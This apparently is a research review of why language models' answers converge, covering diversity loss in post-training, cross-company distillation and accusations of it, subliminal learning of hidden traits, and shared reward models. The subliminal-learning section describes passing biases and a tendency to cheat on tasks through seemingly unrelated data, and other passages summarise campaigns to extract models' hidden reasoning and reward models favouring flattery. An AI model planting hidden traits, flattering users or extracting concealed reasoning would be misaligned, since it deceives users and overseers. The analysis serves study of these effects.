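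*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the best evidence on concentration because it compares three lines of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B that started from the same base model but had different post-training. The Think line learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line continued from the fine-tuned Think model, using examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

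For each line, the researchers collected 16 replies to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

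The same pretraining can therefore lead to very different amounts of variety. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Instruct lost a large part during direct preference optimization (DPO). Before DPO, Instruct had regained some of the variety Think lost, which suggests that broader fine-tuning data can partly undo the narrowing. But the two models ended up with nearly the same amount of variety, so broader data seems to have changed when the variety disappeared more than how much was left.

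RL-Zero kept its variety but was less accurate. Its versions solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

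The trade-off is clearest in stories. After post-training, the Think model used a much wider range of words, but its stories became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader who sees only one story gets a better one, and the loss of variety is noticeable only when many people ask for stories.

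Switching off the Think model's reasoning before it answered didn't bring the variety back. Parikh found that most models gave less conventional answers with reasoning off. These results seem to conflict, but the first test measured how much a model's own answers vary, and Parikh's test, on different models, measured how closely a model's answers match those of other models. Training may set most of the range of answers a model can give, while reasoning still affects which one it picks.

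Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found a similar narrowing in opinions. They had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about the economy from an American survey, each replying as a member of the public. About 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have had to change to match the real spread of opinion, compared with 37% to 46% of the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were, measured by shared word pairs, even at a temperature of 1.5.

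The researchers suggest that a base model can write as many different people, while post-training turns it into a single character, the helpful assistant. Someone who asks the assistant to speak as a voter would then get the assistant's idea of a voter. The researchers also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes a model's output less random. Their results fit both explanations.

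### What makes different models choose the same answer

Most of this evidence concerns how much one model repeats itself. Explaining the similarity between different companies' models requires a cause that pushes them toward the same answers.

That push could come from pretraining, if different base models have much the same preferences in the same order. The census rankings support this for single words. Samanta and colleagues also found that a pattern of random numbers from one base model, OLMo 2, could predict the choices of a fine-tuned model with a different base, Tülu 3. But they again chose the pattern because it matched the fine-tuned answers. The Allen Institute also did the post-training for both models, so the test can't rule out a shared push from post-training.

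The metaphors models use for time suggest that post-training can make their answers more alike. With the assistant-like opening, the Olmo 3 7B base model chose a thief 85% of the time. Fortier and colleagues print one reply about time from each of their four post-trained models at each of the three stages, and all 12 compare time to a river, including the three from Olmo 3 7B. The prompts were different, and the base model's prompt practically invites the stock phrase "time is a thief". Still, if Olmo had kept the preference it showed in that test, the river would be less common in these replies.

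*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* has the most direct measurement. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B after each stage of post-training, using 263 open-ended prompts. The average embedding distance between the two models' replies was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models also became more similar in sentence-by-sentence matching and shared wording, but they grew further apart in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed their replies. So much of the similarity between these two models developed after preference training began.

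As with the trend across releases, part of that fall probably comes from each model repeating itself more. In Fortier and colleagues' data, the average distance among a model's own replies fell between SFT and DPO by 0.032 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.096 for Tülu 3.1 8B, or 0.064 on average. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the distance between the models fell by 0.080. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different embedding models and prompts, but it suggests that growing repetition could account for much of the change.

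The result also comes from only one pair of models, and both were post-trained at the same institute. Their base models came from different developers, so the result does show that post-training can make models with different pretraining more similar. The effect might be smaller, or absent, for models from two companies with separate preference data.

Post-training can also make related models answer differently. In the census, DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, which made V3.2 the third most unusual of the 105 models. Both descend from the same base model, V3, with no new pretraining run in between. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. V3.2 sometimes named Esperanto as a language or the Charleston as a dance. The two models' most common answers differed in 40 categories.

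Most of this gap comes from how widely V3.2 spreads its answers. At temperature 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. The newer model still tends to rank conventional answers highly, but it gives them less often. DeepSeek says V3.2 involved continued training and a new reinforcement learning method, so some of the difference may come from additional text rather than post-training in the strict sense. Either way, two models can share nearly all of their pretraining and differ more than many models from separate companies.

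A comparison of Hermes and Llama also points to post-training, but it is much weaker evidence. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 matters that might affect them, such as shutdown, memory loss and repetitive work. Nous Research built Hermes on the same base weights as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but the two models' preferences correlated at only 0.05. Llama's preferences were much closer to those of DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57), which don't share its weights.

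Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, though, and its preferences didn't correlate above 0.26 with those of any other model. Hung acknowledges that the result could be noise. With only 15 matters to compare, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.05 would be roughly −0.5 to 0.5 even with perfectly clean data. The result justifies little more than running the test again with better data.

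Companies could also push their models towards similar answers by training them all to be helpful assistants. If the base models have all learned from similar text how a helpful assistant talks, this could happen even with entirely separate training examples. The effect of "Sure! Happy to help." fits this idea, since a few words in an assistant's voice were enough to narrow what a base model said. But the three base models still had different favourites for time, nostalgia and hope, so the role alone doesn't explain the agreement on a river. Companies may also share fine-tuning text or preference data, which could favour the same image directly.

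### Base models that have already read chatbots

Pretraining and post-training aren't separate sources for recent models, although the whole argument depends on treating them as separate. The base models in these studies came out in 2024 or later, after people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for more than a year. If one company's post-training gives its model a habit and users publish the model's answers, another company's base model can learn the habit from web text. A test of that base model would then find the habit before any fine-tuning, even though it began in the first company's fine-tuning.

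Jiang and colleagues list synthetic data contamination and data pipelines shared across regions among the possible reasons for the similarity they found. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others to settle on a few images. They suggest that its pretraining may have included more text in the style of instructions and answers. Olmo 3's pretraining also contained such text. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." may work as well as it does because the base models were trained on so many chatbot replies.

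This matters most for the census result, which is the best support for the first premise. A base model may rank oak first because people name oaks when they need an example of a tree, or because thousands of published chatbot answers name them. The probabilities look the same in both cases. Neither Parikh nor Fortier and colleagues traced these preferences to particular pretraining texts, and both found that simple frequency doesn't predict which answer the models prefer.

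A fairer test would use base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If such models from several developers ranked the river and the oak first, human writing would be enough to explain those answers. If they didn't, much of what now looks like an effect of pretraining would come from the post-training of earlier chat models, whose output ended up in the web text used to train later ones.

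## Training on other models' outputs

A chat model can pick up habits from another company's model through web text that the other model generated. Developers can also train on answers they collect from a rival's model, or on a dataset that someone else made with a chat model. Each of these routes probably makes a different set of models similar.

| Route | Models that become alike | Trace it would leave |
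|---|---|---|
| Questioning a rival's model | The new model and the rival's | Unusual answers that only those two give, and account records at the rival |
| Downloading a published dataset | Every model trained on it, and the model that wrote it | The shared answers appear in the dataset |
| Crawling the web | Most models trained after the text went online | Base models trained on older text don't favour the answers |

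Suppose ChatGPT had an odd habit of comparing time to a locksmith. If one company trained its model on answers it had collected from ChatGPT, only that model would pick up the habit. If the answers were in a popular public dataset, models from several companies would pick it up, and they would resemble each other even though none of those companies had used another's model. If users posted the answers online, many later models might learn the habit weakly, because their training data would contain more metaphors that people had written themselves.

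Copying also tends to lose rare answers. If a model gives an answer once in 1,000 replies on average, a dataset of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The most common answers, which models already tend to share, remain in every copy.

### Datasets written by chat models

At first, developers openly trained models on other models' outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Vicuna, which followed later that month, was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

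Open developers still train on other models' outputs and disclose it, as the Allen Institute does for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. American companies also use outputs from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026).

A model can also pick up another model's habits indirectly, through a third model. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, which nobody has established, Inkling could have some of Claude's habits even if Thinking Machines never used Claude.

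Public datasets are the easiest of the three routes to check because anyone can search them. Parikh searched Olmo's fine-tuning data for "serendipity" and proposes fine-tuning the same base model with and without the examples that contain the word, to test whether they make a model favour it.

Training on another model's text doesn't always make a model more conventional. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 both have model-written reasoning in their training history, yet V3.2's answers are far less conventional than V3-0324's. How the developer uses the data evidently matters too.

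### Accusations against rivals

Closed developers disclose much less about the outputs they train on, so most of the public evidence comes from companies that say a rival copied them. These accusations became prominent in January 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train its own (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

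In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Reuters story in The News. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in April that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

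Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also says distillation itself is legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories and gives new counts for five of them.

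| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them can be misleading. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half Alibaba's.

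Anthropic says that Alibaba turned Claude's written reasoning into fine-tuning examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba's exchanges with Claude number about 70 times the 2.15 million examples in Olmo's fine-tuning data, which is enough to affect a model. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of these exchanges were used for training, and Alibaba used some for other work, such as developing its training infrastructure.

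The campaigns also mainly targeted reasoning, coding and using software tools. A model could learn how Claude fixes a bug without learning how Claude answers unrelated questions, such as what its favourite cheese is. Still, training on reasoning examples can affect other kinds of writing. Olmo 3 Think's stories became more similar to each other after such training, although not necessarily more similar to those of the models that wrote the examples.

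OpenAI made a new accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract reasoning that the company's models normally keep hidden. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

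The accused companies have said little in public. In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did reply that Fable had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Two weeks is far too short to build such a model from scratch, but it may be enough for some late fine-tuning, since Olmo 3's entire post-training took about nine days. Xian's reply also doesn't cover older Claude models, and Anthropic says the campaigns it detected mainly targeted its Opus models.

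*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of a SenseTime research institute. He sees an earlier accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on that accusation when the article appeared.

China's Ministry of Commerce says that the charges over K3 lack evidence and that many American companies distill Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denies that Chinese companies use distillation while calling the practice widespread in both China and the United States. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry rejected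 the charge again in September, after US agencies issued an advisory, and called distillation a neutral technique.

The accusers are competitors of the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. But Anthropic names models, dates and quantities, and the public replies don't address them. Some unauthorised distillation very probably took place. How much it changed the resulting models is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* makes a similar point about China's AI industry as a whole. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

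### Models that call themselves Claude

Some models identify themselves as another company's model. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude 15% of the time. A model predicts its reply to "Who are you?" as it does any other text, so a model trained on many replies that begin "I'm Claude" may well say the same.

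Those replies could have come from a distillation campaign, a public dataset or the web. Claude itself might also have written some of the replies that named it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. When the blog post appeared on July 26, Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so people could test the model only through a hosted service.

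If a service forwarded Kimi requests to Claude, a researcher who meant to compare the two models could end up comparing Claude with itself. Researchers can avoid this by running Kimi's released weights on their own computers.

A model that always gets its own name right may still have learned from a rival's outputs, because a developer can easily find and delete the word "Claude" in a dataset, but the metaphors and turns of phrase in the surrounding text would remain.

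### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A trait can sometimes pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers give a teacher model a bias, have it write seemingly unrelated data, and then fine-tune a student model on that data. In the original work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who called this effect subliminal learning, the data included lists of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too.

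The effect needs the two models to share a base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the training software takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, the student's weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

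Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the data is about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also move it towards the teacher's preference for owls. If the student and teacher have different base models, the same change in weights has different effects in each, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also reports a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the signal depends on rare "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Hiding these tokens from the student removed most of the effect.

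The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. Gisler and colleagues reported it for paraphrased text, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated their result. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight further fine-tuning tasks, although unevenly. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost every time, while a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reported that some abilities and a tendency to cheat on tasks also passed to the student, but the results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

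*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* has the most relevant experiment for models from different companies. It trained Qwen on numbers generated by OLMo teachers that favored a certain animal, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen teachers with the same kind of preference. The table shows how often each student then named that animal as its favorite.

| Animal | Qwen, before | Qwen, after OLMo's numbers | OLMo, before | OLMo, after Qwen's numbers |
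|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

The preference fell in four of the six cases and barely rose in the other two. The rise for dogs is slightly larger than sampling error would explain, but the error estimate doesn't include variation between training runs. A test of three animals and one pair of model families can't rule out hidden transfer in general, but the result fits the explanation based on shared weights.

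Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain why models built on separate base models agree about oak trees or rivers. It could matter when one company builds on another's weights. For example, Cursor based its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Ordinary distillation doesn't have this limit. If the teacher's replies compare time to a river, any student can learn to do so, whatever its base model. A developer can therefore avoid copying most of a rival's habits by removing the visible ones from its data, provided that the two base models are different.

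### Inferring distillation from similar answers

Similar answers don't prove that one company copied another. *Artificial Hivemind* found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave unusually similar replies. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's replies, it attributed most of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Direct distillation would explain both results, but so would a shared dataset, training on ChatGPT text from the web, or similar preference training.

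A model's weaknesses are no clearer evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poorer results in cybersecurity and mathematics could point to it, but a company that had put less work into those subjects would get the same results.

Rare answers are better evidence than common ones. The strength of a match depends on how much more likely it is if one model learned from the other:

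P(match | B learned from A) / P(match | B did not)

Suppose model A, asked to name a tree, says oak. If unrelated models say oak 95% of the time and a model trained on A's answers would say it 97% of the time, training makes a match only 1.02 times as likely, so a match is almost no evidence of training. Now suppose A, asked to name a mineral, says pectolite, which appears in only one of every 1,000 answers from unrelated models. If a model trained on A's answers would say pectolite even 20% of the time, training makes a match 200 times as likely, so a match is much stronger evidence.

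An answer can seem rarer than it is. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both named mango as a fruit in all eight runs of the census, while most models said apple. But mango makes up 77% of the answers that aren't apple, so two unrelated models that avoided apple would both say mango about 59% of the time (0.77²).

Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models in the census for shared uncommon answers. A simple test flagged 259 pairs, but two models that both tend to avoid the most common answer will share some of the others by chance. Allowing for this tendency raised the number to 515, and pairs from the same family ranked highest. Models also differ in how rare their uncommon answers are, and two models that both tend to give rarer answers will share more of them by chance. When Parikh allowed for both tendencies, the test flagged no pairs.

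This is weak evidence against distillation, because the test had little chance of detecting it. Claude Opus 4.5 gave something other than the most common answer only 21% of the time, and most of those answers were the second or third most common. That leaves very roughly four of the 96 categories in which it could share a rare answer with another model.

The test also missed known cases. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 on R1's outputs, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs for Inkling. All four models were in the census, but the test flagged neither pair. The census also included Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and several of the Qwen models that Anthropic says Alibaba trained on the two Claude models' reasoning. The test found no match there either, but that doesn't rule out such training, because the test also missed the two cases that the developers themselves disclosed.

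Parikh also pooled the pairs by family and added up the uncommon answers that the two models in each pair shared, giving rarer ones more weight. Pairs from the same family scored 6.01 points higher on average than pairs from different families, compared with the 2.66 points expected from the two tendencies alone. Models from the same family therefore do share particular rare answers, although this could come from the same pretraining, the same fine-tuning data or distillation within the company.

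A stronger test would use many more prompts without a stock answer and compare a suspected copy with successive versions of the other company's model. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. If so, the model MiniMax was training should share more rare answers with the old and new versions than with earlier or later ones. Training on text from a public dataset or the web would be much less likely to produce that pattern.

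## Shared preference data, reward models and annotators

Two companies can push their models toward the same answers if both train on the same judgments about which answers are better, even if they never exchange any text. Those judgments can come from a public dataset, a reward model that anyone can download, or an annotation firm that works for both companies. Open developers document their use of public datasets and reward models fairly well, but the influence of shared annotators is mostly inferred.

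### From choices to scores

Annotators usually choose between two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. The earlier formula for reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, connects the two. If P is the probability that annotators prefer A to B, solving the formula for the scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln [P / (1 − P)]

If annotators choose A half the time, the two scores are equal. If they choose A 73% of the time, A scores one point higher. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

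Developers rarely have more than a few judgments on any one pair of answers, so they train the reward model on many thousands of different pairs. Its scores come to depend on features that winning answers share. If answers with lists win slightly more often, the reward model may score answers with lists higher in general.

The chat model then moves toward high-scoring answers, while the penalty β holds it near its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the point where the two balance. A model that reaches this point has multiplied its original odds of giving A rather than B by

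e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β) = [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β)

Suppose annotators compare two blurbs for a phone case, a plain one and one that starts with "elevate", and prefer the "elevate" one 55% of the time. The blurbs' scores differ by only 0.2, but if β is 0.1, the odds of writing "elevate" become 7.4 times as high. The table applies this to two models that start with different habits.

| Judgments used in training | Model 1 writes "elevate" | Model 2 writes "elevate" | Chance that their styles match |
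|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 55% for "elevate", for both models | 88% | 76% | 70% |
| 55% for "elevate" for model 1, 55% against for model 2 | 88% | 5% | 16% |

Training gives both models a strong preference in either case, but it makes them more alike only if the judgments favor the same answer. With β at 0.05, shared judgments would raise the chance of matching answers to 94%.

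A β of 0.1 is realistic, since the developers of Apertus 1.5 used that value in part of their training. Real training often stops before it reaches the balance point, which makes the effect smaller. Companies that use different annotators will still get judgments that lean the same way if annotators everywhere slightly prefer familiar text to unusual text.

### What open developers reuse

The best-known public preference datasets differ in who judged the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides them roughly into generations. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, used crowd workers. UltraFeedback, from 2023, used GPT-4 instead of people, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer kept paid annotators and checked their work more closely. Later collections, such as Skywork's, combined the best parts of existing datasets, so some judgments appear in more than one dataset.

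UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of seventeen models, according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). The pool included GPT-4, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-4 scored all the answers. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. UltraFeedback may therefore move a model trained on it toward OpenAI's style, even on prompts where no OpenAI model wrote an answer.

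Several developers have used the UltraFeedback preference dataset in training. A processed version helped train Zephyr, an early open chat model, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned a reward model on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, according to *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). Ettinger and colleagues used 22,303 UltraFeedback prompts in Olmo 3's preference training.

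Six more recent reports show a wider range of practices: *Apertus* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

| Model | Preference material | What decided which answers were better |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | That reward model, for uncontroversial prompts |
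| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | HelpSteer3, votes from the Arena leaderboard and synthetic safety data | A reward model built on Qwen3 |
| Dicta-LM 3.0 (Israel) | 150,000 of Tülu 3's preference pairs, plus new ones | For Tülu 3's pairs, the labels that came with them |
| Rufus-Air (Amazon) | Prompts from HH-RLHF | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | One of Olmo 3's preference datasets | A rule that a large Qwen3 model's answer beats a tiny one's |
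| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Prompts from another of Olmo 3's datasets | Two Qwen models acting as judges |

Developers can reuse a dataset's prompts without its preference labels. Shared prompts alone give two models practice on the same tasks but don't teach them the same preferences. Chang and colleagues used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but trained on none of its preference labels. The Apertus 1.5 team likewise discarded the original answers and labels, had 24 models write new answers, and scored those.

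New preference labels can still use the same criteria as older ones. Apertus 1.5's first judge scored answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, the same four qualities that GPT-4 scored for UltraFeedback three years earlier.

In four of the six cases, one of Alibaba's Qwen models was the judge, the basis of the reward model or the source of the winning answers. None of the four chat models was built on Qwen's weights. Qwen may therefore have given models from several other developers similar preferences, but none of the six reports tests this. NVIDIA trained its Qwen-based reward model further on human judgments, which may have removed some of Qwen's preferences.

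NVIDIA has reused its own material too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with the same preference data and the same kind of Qwen-based reward model as Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA has since published the reward model for a larger system, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), so other developers can now use it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for its next model, NVIDIA used a new version of that reward model to compare every answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4. This rewards answers for being better than Gemma's rather than for resembling them, so its effect on similarity is unclear.

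Public reward models are closely related. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a test of reward models, used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) mentions one such link, between Skywork's most downloaded reward model and the higher-scoring INF-ORM. Switching from one to the other may not change the underlying judgments much.

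The second Skywork series, which Apertus and Rufus-Air used, draws on more than 40 public sources. Human annotators checked a small part of the data, language models labelled more of it using the human-checked examples as a guide, and an automatic process filtered the rest. The final training set has 26 million pairs. An open developer would struggle to find a large public dataset that doesn't overlap with it.

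All of this concerns open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their preference data, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled. Shared public data therefore explains similarity among open models better than it explains similarity between GPT and Claude.

### Preferences that reward models have in common

Reward models can also favor the same kinds of answers because they learn the same shortcuts. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such shortcuts: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one of these features. In a pair testing jargon, one answer might say that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For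 each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half.

The four reward models in the test were all trained on the same Skywork data, so their shared biases aren't surprising. The results for three commercial models tested as judges are more relevant to similarity between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore all reward flattery even if each used only its own model as a judge.

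Some of these preferences probably started with people. In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The 65.5% can't be compared directly with the reward models' 89.5% preference for lists, because the two figures come from different kinds of pairs. In the rewritten pairs, the list was nearly the only difference, and the reward models disagreed with most people on only about 15% of them. There is much stronger evidence that the models exaggerated a preference for jargon, which people in the experiment liked far less than the models did.

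Retraining on extra pairs in which the biased answer loses reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Many developers now correct for length in particular. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted Olmo 3's preference data to favour shorter answers, Chang and colleagues took points off long ones, and NVIDIA gave Nemotron-Cascade 2 a bonus for concise answers.

These corrections may help explain why, in Qiu and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, preference training brought the two models' answers closer in meaning but not in their use of headers or their openings and closings. Developers know about biases in form and correct them in different ways. They are much less likely to notice that a reward model scores answers higher for comparing time to a river, so a bias of that kind could remain in every model trained with it.

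### When several answers are equally good

Prompts with many good answers are the hardest for a reward model, because one answer may not be better than another. Jiang and colleagues studied this by collecting 31,250 human judgments on answers to 50 of their open-ended prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, which gave 18,750 ratings, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, which gave the other 12,500 judgments. Most preference datasets have far fewer judgments per item.

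The researchers compared the average human rating with scores from six leading reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally or when they disagreed with each other.

Part of this drop is statistical. Among answers that people rate about equally, the remaining differences in average rating are small and partly due to chance, so even an excellent reward model would match them poorly. Averages are also less precise when raters disagree. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models get much worse at judging such answers.

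Even a small error in a reward model can do harm. Suppose people like two metaphors for time equally, but a reward model scores the river metaphor 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of that metaphor by 7.4, as it did for "elevate". If two developers downloaded this reward model, both of their models would learn the same arbitrary preference. Reward models they had trained separately might have favoured different metaphors. Jiang and colleagues compared reward model scores with human ratings, so their results don't show how often different reward models favour the same answer.

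Developers often remove preference data on which annotators disagree. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it also removes pairs on which careful annotators have different tastes, which might have taught a reward model that both answers were fine.

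### What reward models inherit from their base models

Reward models trained on the same preference data can still favor different answers, because developers build them from existing language models, which may differ. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

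Gemma reward models generally ranked words about relationships higher than Llama ones did, and Llama ones ranked words about achievement and independence higher. The researchers found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities, before any preference training. The two groups still had a good deal in common, with words about relationships making up about five of the top ten for Gemma reward models and nearly four for Llama ones.

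Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed as training went on, which is direct evidence that shared judgments make different reward models more alike. With about 100,000 or more preference pairs, the gap mostly disappeared. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

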